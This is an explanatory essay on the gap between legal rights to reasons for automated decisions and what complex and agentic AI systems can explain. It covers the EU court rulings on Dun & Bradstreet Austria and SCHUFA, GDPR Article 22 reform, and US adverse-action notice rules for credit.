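# The gap between legal demands for reasons and what complex and agentic AI systems can explain

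## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and who needs one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or almost entirely determines, without a human working through the case. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers use it to sort job applications, and American courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require organisations to give reasons for some of these decisions and allow regulators to check them. Many current systems, especially those that act in many steps, do not produce reasons in the form these laws require. The explainability gap is the difference between the reasons a law requires and the reasons anyone can truthfully give for a system's behaviour.

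*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 a year but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. The applicant, a regulator or the lender itself may ask why the loan was refused.

The applicant is the affected person, meaning anyone whom an automated decision concerns or who bears its effects. Wachter and colleagues list three things she may want: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would get her a better result next time. These need different information. The figure of £45,000 gives her recourse, meaning something she can change to get a different decision in future. It may not help with contestability, her ability to show that the past decision was wrong and get it reversed. If the lender's file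 contains a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name, the statement about income can still be true, because a higher income would have outweighed the debt, but it won't reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also find such statements a poor tool for detecting errors in data, and they point out that the affected person has to find the error when contesting a decision.

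A regulator is less interested in a single refusal than in whether the lender treats thousands of applicants lawfully. It may need to know, for example, whether refusals fall more heavily on one ethnic group or whether the system uses information that the law forbids. To find out, it needs documents, test results and sometimes access to the system. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes one reading of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that calls for layered transparency, with meaningful information for individuals and deeper access for regulators and outside experts.

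The lender has to answer both of them. Data protection law calls the lender the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. These may be separate companies, and Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that each may know little about the other's part. The lender also wants explanations for itself, chiefly to find and correct faults. Its engineers need a detailed, technically faithful account, while the applicant needs one she can follow and act on. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) draws this contrast between developers and the subjects of decisions. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) observe in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that companies have a commercial reason to build explanations for the professionals who use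 their systems, but little reason to build them for the people those systems turn down.

### Three truthful letters

A model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into a prediction. For a loan application, these facts, called input features, might include income, existing debt and years at the present address. If x stands for the list of features, the model computes y = f(x), where y might be the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender then refuses everyone whose y is above some threshold. In machine learning, f comes from a training procedure rather than being written by hand. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases.

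Suppose the lender's written policy rules out any loan whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income, and this applicant's would come to 43 per cent. Suppose also that the model never computes that ratio, and that her postcode pushed her score over the threshold. The lender could tell her that its system weighs income, debts, address and repayment history, with income counting most. This is a general description of the system, and it would be equally true for any other applicant. The lender could instead tell her that her postcode tipped the score. This is a causal explanation, which identifies what in the system produced the outcome but does not settle whether a lender may refuse a loan for that reason. Or the lender could cite the 40 per cent rule. This is a justification, an account of why the outcome is right under the applicable rules, whatever produced it.

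A court might accept the 40 per cent rule as a reason. But if the applicant follows it and asks for a smaller loan that brings repayments down to 35 per cent, she may well be refused again because her postcode has not changed. A regulator who reads ten thousand such letters will see a consistent lending policy and miss the role of postcode, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes the same structure in an office. A manager turns down an upgrade, citing lack of budget, while privately worrying about how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of budget is a good reason to refuse, but finding the money would not change the decision.

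A general description of a model can mislead people as well as tell them too little. The technical literature calls an account of the whole model a global explanation and an account of one output a local explanation. Górski imagines a model that gives income half the weight across all its cases, while credit history determines the outcome in one particular case. An applicant in that case who receives only the global explanation may spend a year trying to raise their income when the problem was their credit history.

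Górski nevertheless thinks that consumers need justifications more than technical explanations. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not a description of the neurons that fired during deliberation. A judge also may not simply report that an expert witness has settled the case, and a bank that buys a credit score should likewise not be able to justify its decision just by pointing to the score. This seems right about what the letter should contain, but the comparison with judges is weaker on another point. A judge's stated reasons are open to appeal, and a higher court can decide the case afresh on them. The lender's stated rule might have no influence on what its model does in later decisions, and only a causal explanation would reveal this.

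Huang and Grote use "justification" more widely, for the defence of a model as a whole across everyone it might concern. In this sense, developers and the institutions that make the decisions bear the burden of proof. Model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose, tests and limits, form part of that defence. A model card can show that a credit model is right 90 per cent of the time, but not whether it was right about a particular applicant.

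### Where the obscurity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* traces the opacity of algorithms to three sources: deliberate secrecy, a lack of expertise among the people examining them, and the scale and form of machine learning itself. The distinction matters to lawmakers because disclosure, their most common remedy, works better against some of these sources than others.

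When an automated decision is opaque because the model is secret, a court could quickly fix the problem by ordering disclosure. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used widely in bail and parole decisions, and its owner keeps the formula private. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the tool's documentation suggests that a reader could understand the model perfectly well if the company published it.

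When the obstacle is a lack of expertise, disclosure helps only if the material reaches someone who can understand it. Mansi and colleagues cite a study of public defenders who were trying to challenge forensic software. The defenders had the performance evaluations but still struggled to understand how developers had built the tools. Górski argues that even source code, weights and training data together would give an ordinary borrower nothing to act on. A regulator with statisticians on its staff is better placed to use the same material.

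Disclosure does very little to explain a model's decisions when its scale and form make it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues note that a diagnostic system may contain millions of parameters, far more than anyone can hold in mind, and that the result of training can depend on details as small as the order in which the data arrived. The developer has complete access to such a model and still cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output, so a law requiring full disclosure will give others the model's parameters without the reasons for its decisions.

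### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Developers can deal with this last kind of opacity in two broad ways. One is to build an interpretable model, whose form is constrained so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. The other is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, usually produced by a second, simpler procedure that approximates the model. Two common types of post-hoc explanation are feature attribution, which assigns each input a contribution to the output, and the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, as in the loan example.

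Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models. Her main argument is that post-hoc explanations are not completely faithful, meaning that they do not fully reflect what produced the output. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them. Even when an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, it may rely on different features. Because criminal history correlates with race in American data, a simple model that uses race can reproduce many predictions of a model that does not use it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded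 that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is a three-rule model that predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also increases the risk of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries independently, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>).

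Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take expert time and heavy computation to build, and that a company selling individual predictions has little to gain from a formula short enough to fit on an index card. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, supports her point about computation. It found that models explicitly designed to use few rules or terms took significantly longer to train. Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, they could require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

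*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) gives the most direct numerical reply. Selbæk and Hammer scored predictors by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across their real datasets, the black boxes averaged 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature reached 0.900, and a predictor rebuilt purely from the output of SHAP, a feature attribution method, reached 0.895. They infer that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

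How much this damages Rudin's case is debatable. The accuracy gap is real but small, and it was measured on fixed datasets, which she considers the wrong test. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the model, spotting errors in the data and starting again. The rebuilt predictor does well on average, but even after Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the SHAP curves to fit, the curves reproduced only about 82 per cent of the variance in the black boxes' predictions. The curves also cannot show interactions between factors, for instance a debt that counts heavily against people in new jobs and hardly at all against others. An individual refusal may depend on one of these interactions. Selbæk and Hammer say their measure does not cover auditability, recourse or contestability.

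Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on other grounds. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgments, and people rely on them anyway. Approximate explanations can also be useful. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the image. But unlike a radiologist and a patient, a lender and a refused applicant often want different things. For such settings, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations are so ambiguous, even on simple datasets, that they are partly impossible to contest. The paper concedes that its authors knew of no research testing interpretable models under those conditions.

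For credit scores and similar tabular data, then, Rudin has the stronger argument wherever her approach loses little accuracy and the person has a right to reasons. Her approach provides a faithful causal explanation. Anyone can read the rule that predicts arrest because a man is 19, but its clarity does not settle whether a court should hold his age and sex against him.

### From one prediction to a series of actions

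Much of this debate assumes a system that makes one prediction at a time. Newer systems often use a language model, a very large model that learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment and does this repeatedly to produce a whole answer. An agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over several steps. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as the agent's reasoning engine. The agent also has a memory, tools such as search or database access, and a loop that uses the result of each action to choose the next.

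With y = f(x), all the inputs exist before the model runs. An investigator can alter one of them, run f again and see whether y changes. An agent's action at step t depends on everything so far:

a<sub>t</sub> = g(o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>)

Here each o is an observation, such as a search result, and each a is an action. The agent's earlier actions partly determine what it observes later, and its choice of action often involves some chance, so a second run may take a different path. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of states, actions and observations.

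If the lender replaced its credit model with an agent, the agent might read the application, look up the applicant's employer in a company register, open the entry for a different firm with a similar name, find that firm insolvent, mark her income as unreliable and refuse the loan. An explanation that cited unreliable income would be faithful to the final step, but it would not reveal that the agent had opened the wrong register entry. Zhu and colleagues warn that small early errors can spread through dependent steps in this way, and that they are hard to trace with interpretability methods designed for static models.

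The dispute over interpretable models also offers little help here. Rudin's examples are tables and images, and she proposes no interpretable substitute for a system that reads letters and decides which register to search. On the other side, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) limits its defence to scientific prediction and expressly excludes generative models, which include language models.

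For either kind of system, locating the explainability gap means asking who demanded what, what the system and its operator could supply, and what was missing. In the postcode case, the applicant demanded the reasons for one refusal. The lender could supply a description of its model and a rule that her application did break, but the fact that the rule had played no part in the decision was missing.

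## A refused phone contract in Austria and the European right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how D&B had reached that result. Her case led the Court of Justice of the EU to issue *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main European ruling on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

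CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that it did not have to add to what it had already told her because of its trade secrets. It had sent her a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not tell from it how D&B had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but D&B sent nothing more. CK asked the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make D&B comply. The city refused, saying that D&B had already done enough.

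When CK challenged that refusal, the Administrative Court of Vienna noticed that D&B's explanation did not fit the facts. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the operator's refusal indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. D&B had apparently explained a different result from the one that led the operator to refuse her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose to her. He wanted her to receive at least the personal data D&B had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value each factor took in her case, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. He asked for at least 25 comparable cases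 with the names left in, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of the Advocate General, who proposes a solution before the Court of Justice rules. D&B said the formula was a trade secret, and the comparison cases were other people's personal data. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

### The provisions and the dispute about them

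Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require a controller, in the same words, to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The controller must also tell her whether it makes such decisions, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds. The duty applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 covers.

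Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Uber drivers later went to court over how much human involvement takes a decision outside this rule. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. Where a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles her at least to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) largely bans basing these decisions on especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

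Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards, but none of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create duties by themselves.

In 2017 scholars disagreed about whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, argued that the GDPR would in effect create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a company can give in advance, from an account of a particular decision, given afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains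 data, usually before it has decided anything, so they can require only the general account. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and the three scholars read it the same way. The drafting history also supported their view. The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final version left it in the recital.

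Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information, whatever it is called, is meaningful only if it enables the person to use her rights. They also doubted that the two kinds of account can be separated so neatly. If a model is a fixed function, a complete description of it, combined with the applicant's data, yields the decision in her case.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale argued that even if the right existed, it was probably not the remedy people needed. Individuals have little time or expertise to use it, and machine learning may not produce the sort of explanation lawyers had in mind. Edwards and Veale put more hope in parts of the GDPR that place the burden on companies and regulators, such as impact assessments and certification.

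### Which company made the decision

Before anyone could settle what explanation CK should receive, they had to settle who owed it to her. The phone operator, not D&B, had turned her down, but only D&B knew how it had produced the result it gave the operator. The same problem had already come up in Germany, and the Court of Justice of the EU suspended CK's case from December 2022 until it had decided the German one, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency.

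A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered the three conditions in Article 22(1). The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court found the term broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court held that an agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if a lender "draws strongly" on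 it.

The Court's most persuasive reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would owe one that it generally could not give. The Court also treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an agency may calculate decisive scores only if it meets one of the three exceptions.

But whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score depends on the lender's internal process, which an applicant seldom knows. If a bank treats the score as one item among ten and a loan officer makes a real choice, the score is not decisive and the bank's decision is not solely automated. The applicant may then be unable to claim an Article 22 explanation from either the bank or the scoring company, even if the score badly hurt her application.

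### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the EU resumed CK's case in February 2024, after the SCHUFA ruling, and gave judgment on 27 February 2025. It began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which is equally authentic in every official language. The word used for "meaningful" means roughly "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles", and the Court based its definition on those two.

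The Court then reasoned from purpose that a person cannot sensibly contest a decision under Article 22(3) without understanding the reasons for it. It drew on this and Recital 71 to derive "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

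The words "actually applied" rule out explanations based on a method that was not used. The lender who cites a rule about repayments and income that its model never computed may have offered a sound justification, but has not explained what it applied. D&B's account of equal weighting also fails if another method produced the profile that the operator received. The Court held that CK was entitled to that profile because it was personal data about her. If the two results differed, D&B also had to explain why and describe how it had obtained the real one.

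The form of the explanation matters as well. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. An invented scorecard shows the problem. Suppose a company calculates

S = p<sub>1</sub>(age) + p<sub>2</sub>(address) + p<sub>3</sub>(payment history)

where each p converts a fact into points, and suppose it rejects anyone below 50. An applicant who scores 42 learns almost nothing from the equation. The full tables of points would let her recompute the 42, but she would have to work out for herself which entry mattered. A sentence saying that her address earned 5 points, and that an address in the next band would have earned 15, tells her what happened. It might also prompt her to ask why her address should count at all.

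That sentence is close to the Court's one concrete suggestion. For profiling like D&B's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Russell in the same year that they and Floridi denied that a right to explanation existed. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement would be enough for CK, which is a separate question from whether it helps a person contest a decision.

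Whatever form of explanation the controller chooses, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. She can check whether those data are correct under a different part of Article 15, the general right of access to one's data. This division suits someone whose file contains a stranger's debt, because she needs a copy of the file more than an explanation of the model.

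Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter test, which would require the controller to describe the method, the criteria and their weighting in enough detail for the person to verify "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between these and the result. The Court of Justice of the EU adopted his sentence about a genuine right to an explanation but left this test out of its answer, although the Vienna court had asked directly whether CK must be able to tell if the information was accurate. This omission is the weakest point in the judgment. CK could see that something was wrong with D&B's account only because it described her favourably, yet the operator had turned her away. If D&B had sent an equally false account that ended in a poor score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

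For his own test, though, he relied on regulators' guidelines that recommend telling people the weight of each factor "on an aggregate level", and average weights can badly mislead an individual, as they did Górski's borrower.

The judgment settles two points from the 2017 dispute. The right to an explanation exists, and it covers individual results after the event. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22(3) does not list an explanation, but the Court found the right in Article 15 and used the recital to confirm it. This approach is essentially that of Selbst and Powles, whom Richard de la Tour cites for his view that "meaningful information" must help the person exercise her rights. The judgment does not resolve Edwards and Veale's doubt about the right's value. CK won a final court decision in October 2019 and was still litigating in February 2025 over what it entitled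 her to.

### Trade secrets go to a judge

Austria's data protection act had given D&B a strong defence. It generally denied people access to their data if this would expose the business secrets of the company holding the data or of anyone else. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance.

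A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. That may be all of it, part of it or possibly very little, but the balancing should not end with her being told nothing.

Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be rare. He reasoned that an explanation a person can understand will seldom reveal anything secret, since she is not entitled to the algorithm itself. This is plausible if the explanation describes her own data, but less so if it gives weights, because a few hundred customers who pooled their explanations could begin to reconstruct a simple scorecard.

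The Vienna court had raised the more serious objection that a person who never sees the detail cannot check it or argue from it. Under the arrangement, a judge scrutinises it in her place. In CK's case this could work well, since an expert with D&B's formula, her data and the comparison cases could recompute the score and check whether the company's account was true. But somebody who wants to test the explanation for a refused €10 contract may still need a regulator or a lawsuit.

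### The new rule for consumer credit

Loan applicants now have a second route to an explanation under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer may ask the lender for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. She may then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

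The directive's right to an explanation applies much more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers a score and then refuses the loan, the directive still applies even though Article 22 does not. The consumer does not have to show that the score was decisive, so a bank that treated it as one of ten factors would still owe her an explanation.

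However, the directive puts the duty on the lender, and the SCHUFA judgment rested partly on the finding that lenders generally do not have the information needed to explain a score. A bank that buys scores will have to get usable explanations from the agency, presumably by requiring them in its contract. Where the score is decisive, the consumer can also ask the agency for an explanation under the GDPR, and the agency's explanation may differ from the bank's.

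The new rule would probably not help CK. The directive's definition of a credit agreement excludes continuing services that a consumer pays for in instalments as she receives them, which describes an ordinary phone contract. Buying a handset on deferred payment is more likely to count as credit. Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, which also covers high-risk systems outside lending.

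### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, before the new credit rule took effect, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's version of the article. That version replaces the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make them, though only under the same three exceptions. It also makes the contract exception available even if a human could have taken the decision.

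The first change is partly a matter of tone, since "only where" still rules out everything else. The second is more substantive. On a strict reading of the present text, a phone company cannot easily claim that automation is necessary for the contract if its staff could assess customers. The Commission's wording would remove that objection. But the proposal replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision would have stayed, as would the right to an explanation in Article 15.

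Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, read the Council's February draft as dropping the new structure for Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept a prohibition with limited exceptions and moved the looser reading of contractual necessity into Recital 38. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), left that reading there.

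This is less of a retreat than it may seem, because companies could use Recital 38 to defend automating a decision that their staff could have made. A recital cannot override an article, but the Court used Recital 71 in much the same way, to support a right that no article names.

The Council planned to agree on its position in June, but a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council reached agreement on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the Parliament to the GDPR changes.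 Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the present Article 22 and the explanation duties tied to it remain the law.

### When nobody can state the principles

Judging by the expert's list, D&B used a formula with known factors, values and intervals. Someone at the company could have written down its principles, but D&B kept them secret from CK. A court can deal with such secrecy, but it is much less clear what the standard requires of a lender whose model has millions of parameters and whose developers do not know what principles it applies.

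Such a lender can describe its procedure: it collected certain data, trained the model on past loans and refuses everyone above a certain predicted risk. It can also state the aim of the training, which was to predict missed payments accurately. But it cannot say what the model learned, for instance how it treats a short employment history when the applicant is young and has moved house twice. Goodman and Flaxman anticipated this problem in 2017. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to include how the inputs relate to the predictions, which presupposes that somebody can describe in words what the model learned.

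A lenient reading of the judgment would require the lender only to list the data it used, change the income figure in a copy of the file, run the model again and report what happens. Nobody has to understand the model to do this, and the result is true of the model itself, whereas a simplified substitute might misrepresent it. Almost any fixed model could then meet the standard, and the lender could cite the Court's own suggestion about varying the data to support this reading.

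Still, a result of this kind does not give the applicant a general rule. Learning that £45,000 would have been enough does not tell the applicant that £47,000 would be, because a higher income does not necessarily improve the outcome in a complex model. The lender also chooses which variation to report, so a truthful letter can mention income and leave out postcode.

Read strictly, the judgment requires more than many lenders can provide. If the controller must explain the principles actually applied, and complexity is no excuse, a company that does not know those principles is in breach whenever an applicant asks for them. An approximation added afterwards would not help, since, as Rudin argues, it is never completely faithful. In practice, solely automated decisions about people would require interpretable models. It is hard to believe that the Court meant to impose so large a restriction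 without saying so. National courts will probably accept variation statements, at least for credit scores. If they do, applicants will receive something true and sometimes useful, but less than the explanation that the Court's own definition requires.

Handing the material to a judge also achieves less when the model is opaque. An expert can recompute a score from D&B's formula on paper, but checking an opaque model requires the exact version that was running on the day and the applicant's file as it then stood. Even with both, the expert can check claims about how particular variations in the applicant's data would change the result, but cannot discover principles that the developers themselves don't know.

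An agent built on a language model makes even the lenient reading hard to satisfy. Its log might record every document it opened and every search it made, but that is the kind of step-by-step description the Court found insufficient. The lender also can't test the effect of income by changing it and running the agent once more, because a second run may differ by chance. It would have to run the case many times with each income, and might then tell the applicant that the agent refused her in 80 of 100 runs with her actual income and in 30 of 100 with a higher one. She would know that income mattered, but not why the agent refused her in the run that decided her application.

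## Specific reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit decades before machine learning made those reasons hard to find. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires the statement to identify the principal ones. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this duty applies regardless of how much of the decision was automated, even when a loan officer decides alone.

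Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added other grounds, including race, religion and age, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In a report that year, a Senate committee said it expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. It also expected the reasons to support recourse, by showing refused applicants where their credit was weak, and contestability, by letting them correct a lender that had acted on false information.

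Under Regulation B, a lender may not explain a refusal only by saying that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually comply by using reason codes, which are numbered stock phrases such as "length of employment", each tied to a factor in the decision. Software picks the codes for the factors that hurt the applicant most and prints the phrases in the letter. But even in a very simple model, it is not obvious which factor hurt the applicant most.

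### Two main reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender's scorecard adds up an applicant's points for income, credit use (the share of her available credit she has already borrowed, with more points for a lower share) and the age of her accounts. The pass mark is 60, and she scores 50. To find the main reason for the refusal, the lender can subtract her points for each factor from some comparison group's average for that factor, then choose the factor with the largest shortfall.

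| | Income | Credit use | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 12 | 18 | 20 | 50 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 20 | 22 | 20 | 62 |
| Her shortfall against them | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Average of all applicants | 14 | 30 | 22 | 66 |
| Her shortfall against them | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The applicant's main problem is income when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, but credit use when she is compared with everyone who applied. The Federal Reserve Board's *Supplement I to Part 202*, the official commentary to Regulation B, allows both comparisons. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to either, which is an odd test because the two can differ this much.

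The choice affects what she does next. If the letter names income and she raises her income points to 20, the level of those who just passed, her total reaches only 58 and the lender refuses her again. If the letter names credit use and she raises those points to the general average of 30, her total reaches 62 and she passes. With other numbers the result could be reversed, because neither method looks for the change that would get her accepted. The second comparison also depends on who else applies. An advertising campaign that attracted people with little debt would raise the average for credit use, which could change the main reason for a refusal without any change in the applicant's file or the scorecard.

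The scorecard fully determines the decision, and anyone can check the addition, so the difficulty does not come from opacity. But the principal reason for a refusal depends on what the lender compares the applicant's points with, and the lender need not tell the applicant which comparison it chose. Attribution methods for more complex models require a similar choice.

The commentary is stricter about whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The lender must cite factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender that cited a repayment rule while its model relied on postcode would fail this test, much as it would fail the European requirement to explain the principles "actually applied". However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length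 of residence" as a reason without indicating whether two more years at the same address would have helped.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose more when they have used a credit score from an outside agency. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), the notice must generally contain the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it. It must also tell applicants of their right to a free credit report and to dispute errors in it. This gives an American applicant more than SCHUFA gave OQ, who never learned the factors behind her score. But the factors that lowered a score may differ from the reasons for a refusal. A late payment might lower an applicant's score, for example, while the lender refuses the loan because her income is too low. The lender must therefore still give its own reasons under ECOA.

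### Complexity is no excuse

Responsibility for Regulation B passed from the Federal Reserve Board to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed whether a lender must still give specific reasons when its algorithms are too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. The bureau's short answer, quoted in Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), was "Yes". A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* adds that the bureau's answer covered black-box models used in any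 aspect of the credit decision.

The bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's argument about faithfulness, but the bureau did not ban post-hoc explanations, so lenders remain free to show that a particular method works.

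A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with lenders that picked the nearest phrase from the checklist in Regulation B's sample form. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, for example, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably need to say more than "purchasing history". The checklist was written for older kinds of lending, so lenders could rely on it less when their models used more unusual data.

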